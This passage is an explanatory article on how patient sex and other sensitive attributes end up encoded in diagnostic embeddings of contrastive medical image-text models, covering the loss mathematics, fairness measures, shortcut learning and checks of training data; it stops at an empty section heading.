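# How sex and other sensitive attributes leak into diagnostic embeddings in contrastive medical image-text models

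## Contrastive medical models and the three questions to ask about sex

A contrastive medical image-text model learns from scans and the text that goes with them, such as chest X-rays and the reports that radiologists write about them. It turns each scan into an embedding, a list of numbers from which software can then read a diagnosis. BiomedCLIP, one of the models in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), produces 512 numbers per image. Developers want those numbers to describe disease. Often they also reveal whether the patient is a man or a woman, and sometimes the patient's age or race. Sex, age and race are sensitive attributes: patient characteristics on which a diagnosis should not rest without medical reason. Attribute leakage means that someone can recover such a characteristic from an embedding meant for diagnosis. (It has nothing to do with test data slipping into a training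 set, which machine-learning researchers also call leakage.)

*Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020) introduced ConVIRT, a contrastive method that learned from X-rays and their reports. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, simplified ConVIRT and trained the result, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, then started from CLIP's trained weights and trained further on 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports to produce CheXzero. Google's MedSigLIP, which the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes, learned from more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, and nearly all of the images were small patches of microscope slides.

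### Two encoders and one loss

Every such model has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is a neural network that turns the pixels of a scan into an embedding. The text encoder does the same for the caption, which is any text paired with the scan in training, such as a radiology report, a clinical note or a filled-in template. *NeuroLIP* (Yang and Li, 2025), for example, pairs brain scans with a template that has slots for diagnosis, sex and age. Both embeddings have the same number of entries, so one can compare them directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which scales each embedding to length 1, multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

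Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of a scan and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. It works on a batch of N pairs at a time. Comparing every scan with every caption gives N² similarities, of which N belong to real pairs and the remaining N² − N to mismatches. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, lightly adapted, the CLIP loss is

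$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of scan $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption. Both are scaled to length 1, so $x_i\cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity of scan $i$ and caption $j$. The index $j$ runs over the whole batch. The model also learns $t$, a positive scale factor; a larger $t$ makes small differences in similarity count for more.

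The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, given scan $i$ and all N captions. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the right scan, given one caption and all N scans. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and each scan has similarity 0.8 to its own caption and 0.6 to the other. CLIP's training starts with $t$ at 1/0.07, or about 14.3. At that setting, both fractions are 0.95 and the loss is about 0.06. If all the similarities were equal, the fractions would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Over many batches, training adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower the loss. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, and Tiu and colleagues used batches of 64.

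The loss treats every caption except a scan's own as wrong. This is a rough assumption in medicine, because two patients with the same pneumonia may have nearly the same report. For this reason, *SCCL-DT* (2026), a method for chest X-rays, masks mismatched pairs that look unusually similar.

Zhai and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice test with a sigmoid loss, which treats each combination of scan and caption as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together. Models trained this way are called SigLIP, and MedSigLIP is a medical model derived from them.

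### Reading a diagnosis from the embedding

After training, the model has embeddings but no diagnoses. There are two common ways to get one.

The zero-shot way needs no labelled patients. The user writes one phrase for the presence of a disease and one for its absence, say "atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung) and "no atelectasis", and runs both through the text encoder. With $x$ for the scan's embedding and $y_+$ and $y_-$ for those of the two phrases, the probability of disease is

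$$p=\frac{e^{t\,x\cdot y_+}}{e^{t\,x\cdot y_+}+e^{t\,x\cdot y_-}}$$

Tiu and colleagues compared each disease with its own negation rather than with other diseases, because one patient can have several at once. CheXzero reached an average AUROC of 0.889 over five conditions, while the best model trained on labelled scans reached 0.931. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Users choose the phrases, and practice varies. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared the name of the disease with "Chest No Findings", while Google's team averaged the embeddings when it had several phrases for a class. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) applies the same method to three-dimensional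 scans.

The other way to diagnose from embeddings is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the embeddings of patients whose diagnosis is known, leaving the encoder frozen. The simplest probe is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For MedSigLIP, a probe raised AUROC from 0.759 to 0.857 in grading diabetic eye disease, but did not improve it in classifying invasive breast cancer on slides (0.933 zero-shot, 0.930 with the probe).

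Both methods score disease with a weighted sum of the numbers in the scan's embedding. For the zero-shot method, rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of disease equal $t\,x\cdot(y_+-y_-)$, so the phrases set the weights. The other method learns its weights from labelled patients. In both methods, any other information in the embedding can change the diagnosis only by changing this sum.

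Sourget and colleagues found that the zero-shot probabilities from CheXzero and two other models were all close to 0.5, even though CheXzero and one of the others, MedCLIP, ranked patients reasonably well. Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off for each disease to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, and several of the fairness measures below depend on that choice.

### Encoding, dependence and error gaps

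The zero-shot method used for disease can also predict sex. Tiu and colleagues trained a version of CheXzero on full reports, gave it the phrases "the patient's sex is male" and "the patient's sex is female", and got an AUROC of 0.936 without showing it any labels. The embedding plainly contains information about sex, but whether this is a problem is harder to say because it involves three different questions. The first is encoding, or whether sex can be read from the embedding. The second is dependence, or whether removing or altering the sex signal changes the diagnosis. The third is whether there is an error gap, meaning that the model makes more mistakes for one sex than for the other.

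A model can encode sex without depending on it for diagnosis. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that rises with lung damage and one that is +1 for men and −1 for women. A probe can read sex perfectly from the second number, but a diagnosis that puts all its weight on the first does not use sex at all. In real embeddings, a single entry may carry a bit of both signals, but a sex signal at right angles to the diagnostic weights still does not affect the diagnosis. Encoding and dependence also differ in practice, since *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) found that the amount of demographic information in a model did not predict the model's reliance on it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, considered it unclear how to establish that a model uses what it encodes.

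The fact that a model encodes a sensitive attribute is also poor evidence that its diagnostic performance differs between groups. Sourget and colleagues tested six CLIP-type chest X-ray models. A small neural network could read sex from the embeddings of all six, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.97, but diagnostic performance differed only modestly between men and women, and less than it did between age groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) likewise reports small fairness gaps for atelectasis, although demographics were strongly readable. By contrast, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that its models for chest X-rays, eyes and skin both encoded sensitive attributes and performed unequally across groups, and it concludes that the encoding leads to the gaps. That may well be right for some models, but an unbalanced dataset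 could cause both the encoding and the gaps, so finding them together does not show that one caused the other.

A model's dependence on a sensitive attribute and its error gap between groups can each occur without the other. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, studied a skin model that missed acne more often in older patients. When the researchers trained versions with more and less age information, the unfairness did not change systematically, so something else was causing it. They had reason to suspect age, because the model's embedding held plenty of information about it and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest.

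Conversely, a model can have equal error rates because it depends on sex. Suppose a disease enlarges an organ that is normally larger in men. A model that judges size alone will flag too many healthy men and miss too many sick women, but correcting for sex can avoid this imbalance.

### Shortcuts and legitimate use

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Sex is often a shortcut, but there are medical reasons for some uses of it. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and androgenetic alopecia, a form of hair loss, is more common in men; a model that ignores this may do worse for everybody. They also note that using sex this way can harm patients who don't fit the pattern, such as men with breast cancer.

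An invented cohort makes the difference concrete, and it will serve for worked examples from here on. It has 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The diagnosis is present in 70% of the men and 30% of the women:

| | With the diagnosis | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Women | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose a scan shows a sign that is twice as common in patients with the disease as in those without, for either sex. Before the scan, the odds of disease are 7 to 3 for a man and 3 to 7 for a woman. The sign doubles both odds, which gives probabilities of 82% for the man and 46% for the woman. With a cut-off at 50%, only the man would be diagnosed with the disease, even though both scans show the same sign.

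If the disease really is that much more common in men wherever the hospital uses the model, this reasoning is sound. But suppose the 70 and 30 come from recruitment, for instance because one clinic supplied mostly sick men and another mostly healthy women, and that half of each sex has the disease in the population the model will serve. The correct probability is then 67% for both, and the model wrongly clears the woman because of how the dataset was assembled. The model does the same arithmetic in both situations, so one has to know where the difference in rates comes from to distinguish them, and inspecting the embedding alone cannot reveal that.

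Brown and colleagues offer a working criterion for cases where nobody can fully answer that question. They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to define "considerably".

In these studies, "sex" is a data column with two values. The sample in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* has 42,884 patients, 23,623 male and 19,261 female. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026), a study of glaucoma detection, calls the column "gender" and also has two groups. Results from such data cannot show how a model performs for intersex patients or anyone else the column does not describe.

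### Five measures

The table defines the usual measures and applies them to two imaginary models on the example cohort: a sex-only rule that classifies every man as ill and every woman as healthy, and a model that diagnoses every patient correctly. The fairness formulas follow Elhabebe and colleagues.

| Measure | Definition | Sex-only rule | Perfect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it, with ties counting half | 0.70 | 1.00 |
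| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | Men 1.00, women 0.00 | 1.00 for both |
| Demographic parity difference | Highest minus lowest share of patients flagged, across groups | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Equalized odds difference | The larger of two gaps between groups: in sensitivity, or in the share of healthy patients flagged | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Equity-scaled AUC | Overall AUROC divided by 1 plus the sum of each group's distance from it | 0.50 | 1.00 |

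The sex-only rule has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within either sex, because it contains no information about disease beyond the patient's sex. Its overall AUROC of 0.70 would still look like that of a mediocre but real diagnostic model.

Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. It ignores who is ill, so even a perfect diagnosis has a demographic parity difference of 0.40 in this cohort. Any model that flagged equal shares of men and women would get at least 400 of the 2,000 patients wrong. Where disease rates differ between the sexes, a difference above zero is not evidence of a fault. Equalized odds is the better guide there because it compares sick men with sick women and healthy men with healthy women.

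Equity-scaled AUC needs the most care because the name covers several formulas. Elhabebe and colleagues divide the overall AUROC by one plus the sum of each group's distance from it. For a CLIP baseline on glaucoma, they report an AUROC of 0.684 overall, 0.654 for women and 0.723 for men. The distances are 0.030 and 0.039, so the score is 0.684 divided by 1.069, or 0.64. *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages the distances instead of adding them, and *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces them with the standard deviation of the group AUROCs. On the example cohort, the sex-only rule would score 0.50 with the sum, 0.58 with the average and 0.70 with the standard deviation. The standard deviation imposes no penalty because the rule is equally useless within both sexes.

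## How contrastive training puts sex into a diagnostic embedding

The contrastive loss falls whenever the embeddings carry information that helps match scans with their own captions, and it has no separate term for sex or disease. A patient's sex can help with this matching in three ways. The caption may state it. The caption may omit it but give a diagnosis that is more common in one sex. Or sex may correlate with something else that shows in both the scan and the text, such as the hospital that produced them.

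### Captions that state the patient's sex

Suppose each caption in a batch of 32 scans gives only the patient's diagnosis and sex, as NeuroLIP's template nearly does. If the batch contains eight sick men, eight healthy men, eight sick women and eight healthy women, it has only four different captions, each occurring eight times.

If the embeddings carry no information, the model can do no better than give each caption a probability of 1/32, and the loss is −ln(1/32) = ln 32, or 3.47. If the embeddings show the diagnosis but not the sex, then for the scan of a sick man, the model can exclude the 16 captions of healthy patients but can't distinguish among the other 16. The right caption gets a probability of 1/16, and the loss drops to ln 16, or 2.77. Embeddings that show sex but not diagnosis give the same loss, because the model can exclude the 16 women's captions instead. Embeddings that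 show both leave eight captions. These are identical, so the model can't tell them apart, and the lowest possible loss is ln 8, or 2.08.

| What the embeddings show | Captions left to choose from | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 3.47 |
| Diagnosis only | 16 | 2.77 |
| Sex only | 16 | 2.77 |
| Both | 8 | 2.08 |

The counts are the same when the model matches captions to scans, so both halves of the CLIP loss take these values. Encoding sex lowers the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, as much as encoding diagnosis does, regardless of which the model learns first.

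The arithmetic depends on the excluded captions getting almost no probability, which is easy to achieve. For example, each embedding could consist of two numbers, one for diagnosis and one for sex, each either +0.71 or −0.71. A scan and a caption have a similarity of 1 if they agree on both, 0 if they agree on one and −1 if they agree on neither. At CLIP's starting scale factor of 14.3, a caption that agrees on only one gets less than a millionth of the probability of a caption that agrees on both.

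These reductions in the loss are amounts of information. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) notes that the one-directional version of this loss, called InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two embeddings, which is how much one reveals about the other. The bound is ln N minus the loss. In the example it is 3.47 − 2.08 = 1.39 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), or two yes-or-no facts at 0.69 nats each.

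Real reports contain far more than two facts. If a model can already match every scan to its report by fractures, tubes and fluid, also encoding sex doesn't help. Sex helps only while the model still confuses some men's scans with women's reports. Larger batches offer more chances for such confusion. Matching pairs within a batch of 64, as in CheXzero's training, can use at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, of information, while matching within CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs can use up to 10.40 nats.

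A model can learn to encode sex even if most captions don't mention it. If a random 10% of captions state sex, in a group with equal numbers of men and women, the captions carry on average 10% of the 0.69 nats of information about sex that they would carry if all of them stated it. CheXzero's zero-shot success at predicting sex looks like an example. Training must have linked words such as "male" and "female" to anatomy, most likely through the full reports, although CLIP's original training may have contributed.

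An encoder may learn one fact better than another even when both reduce the loss equally. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when one shared feature is much easier to learn than the rest. They added meaningless identifiers to everyday photographs and their captions, then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model from scratch. Both models mainly learned the identifiers rather than the content that the captions described. Two existing methods for reducing shortcuts helped only partly. A template that prints the sex in every caption resembles this set-up if sex is easier to see in a scan than disease is. The effect should be milder, though, because a feature with two values can reduce the loss by at most 0.69 nats, and the model can still reduce it considerably by learning other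 features.

### Captions that give only the diagnosis

Suppose now that the captions say "disease" or "no disease" and never mention sex. In the example cohort, where 70% of the men and 30% of the women have the diagnosis, sex still helps to guess the caption. Without any knowledge of the patient, the two captions are equally likely and the uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For a man it is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)=0.611$$

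and for a woman it is the same with the two shares swapped. Sex therefore carries 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats about the diagnosis.

The contrastive loss falls by exactly this amount. A batch of 40 that mirrors the cohort has 14 sick men, 6 healthy men, 6 sick women and 14 healthy women. If a model can detect only sex in the scans, its lowest loss comes from assigning a man's scan a probability of 3.5% for each of the 20 "disease" captions (70% in total) and 1.5% for each of the other 20, with these values swapped for a woman's scan. The average loss is then 0.7 × 3.352 + 0.3 × 4.200 = 3.607, which is 0.082 lower than the ln 40 = 3.689 for a model that assigns every caption the same probability.

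That is about 12% of the loss reduction the encoder would get from learning sex if every caption stated it. So stating sex in roughly one caption in eight pushes the encoder to learn it about as strongly as a 70:30 imbalance does. This comparison can help readers decide whether report wording or cohort make-up is the bigger concern.

Sex also stops helping by this route once the embedding shows the diagnosis, because sick men and sick women have the same caption. How much sex lowers the loss therefore depends on how well the scan shows the disease. Suppose a visible sign is present in a certain share of sick patients and absent in the same share of healthy ones, for both sexes. The table gives, in nats, how much the sign alone lowers the loss and how much further sex lowers it.

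| Sign matches the diagnosis in | Saved by the sign | Further saved by sex |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of patients (an uninformative sign) | 0 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.030 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.003 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0 |

In the 90% row, 90% of patients with the sign have the disease, but the figure is 95% for men and 79% for women, so using the patient's sex still improves a model's prediction slightly. With a 99% sign, sex adds almost nothing. An unbalanced cohort therefore pushes the encoder to learn sex most strongly when the disease leaves only faint traces in a scan.

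"Weak" here means hard for the encoder to detect, though not necessarily for a radiologist. Early in training, the encoder can't yet detect even the obvious signs, so every dataset starts near the top of the table. If sex is easy to detect, the encoder may well learn it first. Once the encoder can detect the disease signs clearly, sex adds little to matching, but that doesn't mean training will erase it.

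Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, proved a related result for the supervised contrastive loss, which uses no text. This loss pulls together images with the same label and pushes the others apart, much as diagnosis-only captions do when all sick patients share a caption. They showed that when each label occurs mostly with one value of a sensitive attribute, the loss falls as the embeddings gain information about that attribute. The encoder cannot distinguish the information it should learn from the information it should not, so it learns both.

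In the example cohort, two randomly chosen sick patients are the same sex 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 42% for a sick patient and a healthy one. Moving patients of the same sex closer together therefore brings together a larger share of the pairs that should be close (two sick patients) than of the pairs that should be apart (one sick, one healthy).

The proof requires the favoured group to outnumber each of the others by a factor of at least the square of the number of labels, which for two labels means 4 to 1. The example cohort, at 7 to 3, falls short of that, although with two labels the pair count favours learning sex at any imbalance. A more restrictive assumption is that patients of the same sex are, on average, only slightly more similar in the embedding than patients of different sexes. This is reasonable early in training but stops being true once the embedding separates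 the sick from the healthy, because in biased data most patients of the same sex also share a diagnosis. Adding sex to the embedding would then raise the loss, because it would split the sick, whom the loss pulls together, into two clusters. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to encoders that cannot yet tell the diagnosis, which agrees with the table.

An experiment by Park and colleagues supports the mechanism. They trained on photographs of celebrities, with "attractive" as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. The ordinary supervised loss gave an accuracy of 80.5% and a score of 30.5 on their equalized-odds measure, where lower is fairer. They then changed the loss so that it pushed each face away only from faces of the same sex with a different label. Sex cannot help to tell those faces apart, just as it could not help to match captions in a batch of only men. This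 change and a reweighting of small groups together lowered the equalized-odds score to 6.5, while accuracy fell to 79.1%.

### Sex that travels with the site, the scanner or the treatment

The encoder can also acquire a sex signal without learning about male and female anatomy. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, cite a pneumonia detector that relied on watermarks in chest X-rays. The watermarks identified the hospital, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. Hospitals can also differ in their share of men and women, so a watermark can carry information about sex too.

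Suppose one clinic contributes 900 men and 100 women to a dataset, and another contributes 100 men and 900 women. Their scanners produce slightly different images and their radiologists use different stock phrases, so both the scan and the text contain information about the clinic. An encoder that learns to recognize the clinic can reduce its contrastive loss by up to 0.69 nats. A probe later trained to predict sex from these embeddings will get an AUROC of 0.90 from the clinic alone.

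Sex can also serve as a proxy for the clinic. In this dataset, sex carries 0.368 nats of information about which clinic wrote the report, more than four times what it carries about the diagnosis in the example cohort. The qualification about weak signs also applies here. If the scanner leaves a clear mark on every image, the encoder can identify the clinic from that mark and gains nothing from anatomy.

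Treatments work in the same way. If more men than women in a dataset have pacemakers, and radiologists mention pacemakers in their reports, the embedding will encode pacemakers and so some information about sex. Nobody would want to remove these mentions, since they describe the scan correctly. Site, scanner and treatment all make a high probe score ambiguous, because the score may reflect anatomy, equipment or both. Repeating the test within one clinic and on one type of scanner at least removes the effect of equipment.

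### What image-text training keeps and what it drops

The three routes explain why the embedding encodes sex. Theoretical and experimental results only partly agree on the separate question of whether omitting sex from the captions keeps it out of the embedding.

The theory assumes that hidden factors generate the scan and its text. Daunhawer and colleagues distinguish content, which the two share exactly, from style, which may change between them, and from factors that belong to only one, such as image noise. Under their assumptions, contrastive training can recover the content as a block, which means that the content part of the embedding is an invertible function of the content factors. It holds all of the content and nothing else, though each number in it need not correspond to a single factor. The assumptions include smooth and invertible links between factors and data, and the proof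 uses the limit of the loss as the number of mismatched pairs grows to infinity.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to captions that omit some facts or get them wrong. It proves that the ideal image embedding depends only on the facts the captions report reliably. An omitted fact may still be predictable from the embedding, but only through its correlation with the reported ones.

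If the captions in the example cohort state only the diagnosis, the ideal embedding contains only the diagnosis. A probe could still predict that sick patients are men and healthy ones are women, and it would be right 70% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.70. This is a useful baseline, because a model that has learned no anatomical differences between the sexes would seem to encode sex moderately well.

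The experiments by Cai and colleagues largely agreed with the theorem. In a simulation with ten independent factors, a small neural network could recover the captioned factors almost perfectly from the embeddings, but hardly any information about the omitted ones. When the factors were correlated, it could partly predict some omitted ones. The results were similar for computer-generated images of objects. When the captions gave only an object's shape, the network could predict only the shape. When they also gave its position, the network could partly predict its colour too, because the dataset ties colour to position.

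The theorem may not apply to a medical model, for two reasons. It concerns a stand-in for the contrastive loss, which may have a different minimum. It also assumes that the embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are facts the captions reliably state, so encoding anything else would displace something useful. BiomedCLIP's embedding has 512 numbers, which is probably more than it needs for those facts.

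Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, reached a less reassuring result. They note that the loss rewards the embedding for keeping shared information but does not penalize it for keeping the rest. To measure how much remains, they trained image encoders on three sets of simple pictures whose properties vary independently. They gave the text side every property except one, then used a linear classifier to predict the missing property from the image embedding. If training had removed that property, the classifier would have reduced the uncertainty about it by 0%.

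The actual reductions in uncertainty varied widely. For the colour of objects, they were 54% and 69% in the two datasets that had colours. For location, they were between 9% and 16%. For shape, the reduction was 77% in one dataset and about 10% in the other two. The properties were independent, so correlation with the captions can't explain why the encoders kept information they did not need.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to with the near-complete removal that Cai and colleagues observed. Both groups used versions of the MPI3D dataset, but Cai and colleagues included colour in every MPI3D caption, so they did not test the removal of colour there, the property that proved most persistent. When they omitted colour from the captions of their computer-generated objects, it became unpredictable. Their training also compared images with other images, which may have changed what the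 encoder kept. Neither group tested an attribute like a patient's sex.

Almudévar and colleagues found that deeper encoders kept less of the missing property, as did encoders trained with a higher temperature, which corresponds to a smaller scale factor $t$ in the CLIP loss. Replacing the convolutional encoder with a small vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to each other, reduced what remained of location to between 1% and 3% but hardly affected colour. If properties of the whole image tend to survive, sex probably does too, since it shows in the overall build of the chest.

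They also tried to remove the unwanted information by penalizing the distance between the embeddings of a matching pair. This worked at a fixed temperature. When the temperature was learned, as in CLIP, training lowered it in response, and the heaviest penalties left about as much unwanted information as no penalty.

Information that an image shares with its text cannot always be separated, even in principle, from information found only in the image. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work on data in which the two are entangled, so an embedding that keeps all of the shared information must also keep some of the image-only information. Heart size is a plausible medical example. Radiologists report enlarged hearts, so the embedding has to reflect heart size, and healthy hearts are on average larger in men. An encoder could in theory store only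 whether the heart is too large for the particular patient, but to work that out it would first have to take the patient's build into account.

### When text weakens the sex signal

When captions never mention sex, contrastive training may still remove some information about it from the image embedding, even though the loss does not penalize that information directly. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scalable Medical Image Encoders Beyond Text Supervision*, give the example of the phrase "No cardiopulmonary process", which is common in reports on healthy chest X-rays. Training pulls all the scans with this phrase towards nearly the same text embedding, and differences between healthy bodies, including those between men and women, only make that harder.

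The paper that introduced RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without any text, compared it with two image-text encoders. All three encoders stayed frozen while a linear classifier predicted patients' characteristics from about 60,000 scans whose reports noted "no findings". Age, weight and body mass index were each divided into five ranges.

| | RAD-DINO | BiomedCLIP | BioViL-T |
|---|---|---|---|
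| Training data | 838,000 chest X-rays, no text | 15 million image-text pairs from journal articles | 197,000 chest X-rays with 174,000 report texts |
| Image size in pixels | 518 × 518 | 224 × 224 | 512 × 512 |
| Accuracy for sex | 99.6% | 86.0% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy for age | 72.3% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Accuracy for weight | 62.4% | 52.8% | 43.8% |
| Accuracy for body mass index | 71.3% | 54.2% | 47.6% |

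All the patients had the same "no findings" result, so a probe could not predict their sex from a diagnosis, and any signal it found must have come from anatomy or from things like equipment. But text should suppress anatomy the most on scans like these, so the gap might be smaller for patients whose reports describe a variety of findings.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of text, because the models also differ in training data and network design. RAD-DINO had more than four times as many chest X-rays as BioViL-T, and only about 222,000 of BiomedCLIP's pairs contained any X-rays. Pérez-García and colleagues expect data and resolution to matter less for sex and weight, because these show in large features such as the bones, the layer of fat and the width of the central chest. The results offer some support for this on resolution, because BioViL-T received much larger images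 than BiomedCLIP but yielded less information about sex. The researchers also trained a version of RAD-DINO on the same amount of data as BioViL-T and used it to generate reports. Including it in this test would have made the comparison better.

Differences in training captions may explain why sex was easier to predict from BiomedCLIP than from BioViL-T. Journal articles often introduce a patient by age and sex, whereas chest X-ray reports generally do not mention them, so BiomedCLIP may have seen more text that mentions sex. Nobody has tested this explanation for these models, and it does not fit age, which was easier to predict from BioViL-T.

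Even the lowest accuracy, 75.1%, is far from showing that text removes information about sex. It is well above chance if men and women are about equally common, and other contrastive models encode sex almost perfectly, with AUROCs near 0.98. The comparison does make it plausible that captions that don't mention sex weaken the signal. It is also evidence against the idea that image-text training is the source of the problem, since sex was easiest to predict from the encoder trained without text. Scans show sex very clearly, and an encoder that learns to represent them in detail will pick it up unless something discourages it.

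Pérez-García and colleagues argue that an encoder should capture age and sex because clinicians use them in their decisions. They found no sign that RAD-DINO was less fair than the other models in outlining anatomy or generating reports, but they did not check diagnostic classification in that analysis.

Weaker encoding of an unwanted feature would matter most if it also made the diagnosis depend less on that feature. Palepu and Beam's study is relevant here, although it used symbols stamped on chest X-rays rather than sex. They assigned a symbol to each of five chest conditions and stamped symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. On 90% of the stamped X-rays, the symbols matched the patient's conditions, and on the rest they marked the conditions the patient did not have. The symbols therefore correlated with the diagnosis, but the reports never mentioned them. They trained one network on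 diagnostic labels and another with the same design on the reports, using a CLIP-style method.

The main test put each symbol only on images from patients without the condition. A model that ignored the symbols would have its usual AUROC, and one that followed them would fall below 0.5. The network trained on labels averaged 0.001, so it relied almost entirely on the symbols. The image-text model, used zero-shot, did better at 0.165, but it still relied on the symbols far more than on the disease, even though no report had mentioned them. The symbols' correlation with the diagnosis was enough for the model to learn them, as the calculation for captions without sex would suggest.

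The larger difference appeared after both networks trained further on a small set of X-rays without symbols. On the misleading images, the label-trained network barely recovered, with an AUROC of 0.012, while the image-text network rose to 0.648. The two were almost level on ordinary X-rays, at 0.814 and 0.804, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. An image-text network that had never seen the symbols scored 0.819 on the misleading images, so a good part of the damage remained.

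It is uncertain how far this applies to sex. Palepu and Beam say their symbols were probably more strongly tied to the diagnosis than shortcuts usually are, and each symbol was a small, sharp mark, whereas signs of sex appear throughout the body. In a later review, *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning does not remove bias that arises when training aligns images with text, and that developers should therefore address it during pretraining. The symbol experiment suggests a milder conclusion, that further training on clean data can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without eliminating it.

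## Checking the patients and the captions first

Each route by which sex can enter an embedding leaves traces in the training data, so an auditor can check the patient records and captions before running the model. The findings affect how to interpret every later test.

### Diagnosis by sex

The basic check is a table of patients by sex and diagnosis. Each patient should count once, because someone with ten follow-up scans would otherwise weigh as much as ten people. The odds ratio summarizes the table: it is the odds of having the diagnosis for men divided by the odds for women, so 1 means no association. In the example cohort it is

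$$\frac{700/300}{300/700}=\frac{700\times 700}{300\times 300}=5.4$$

For an approximate 95% confidence interval, one multiplies and divides this ratio by

$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{700}+\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{700}}\right)=1.21$$

which gives 4.5 to 6.6. With a tenth as many patients in the same proportions, the interval would run from 3.0 to 10.0.

The odds ratio has an advantage over percentages because it doesn't depend on how many healthy patients a dataset includes. If the example cohort kept all its sick patients but only one in ten of its healthy ones, 96% of the men and 81% of the women would be ill. The percentages would be much closer together, but the odds ratio would still be 5.4.

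The sex ratio among patients with a disease can mislead unless one compares it with the ratio in the whole dataset. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (Minot, Cheney and colleagues, 2021) lists the ten most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. Men account for 55% of the hypertension cases but also 56% of all patients, so hypertension has almost no association with sex in this dataset. Coronary atherosclerosis (65% men) and urinary tract infection (61% women) are associated with sex.

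Patients of unknown sex need their own row. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with reports, and gives sex and age for 94.6% of its 60,547 patients but race for only 79.0%. It warns that the patients with missing data may differ systematically from the rest. Adding 100 ill patients of unknown sex to the example cohort would give an odds ratio of 4.1 if they were all women and 6.2 if they were all men.

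Diagnoses that only one sex can have don't belong in the comparison, because one cell of the table is zero, which makes the odds ratio zero, infinite or undefined. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) tested whether software can predict sex from tissue samples. It excluded the prostate, breast, cervix, ovary, uterus and placenta and kept 19 other groups of organs.

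If a probe is trained to read the diagnosis, its training patients need a table too. According to *Shortcut or Overlap?*, a probe's reliance on demographics depends on how the diagnosis relates to them in the probe's training data. Balancing the image-text pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will diagnose without relying on demographics. Only testing the model can show whether a high odds ratio has made it depend on them.

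### Within each site, scanner and age band

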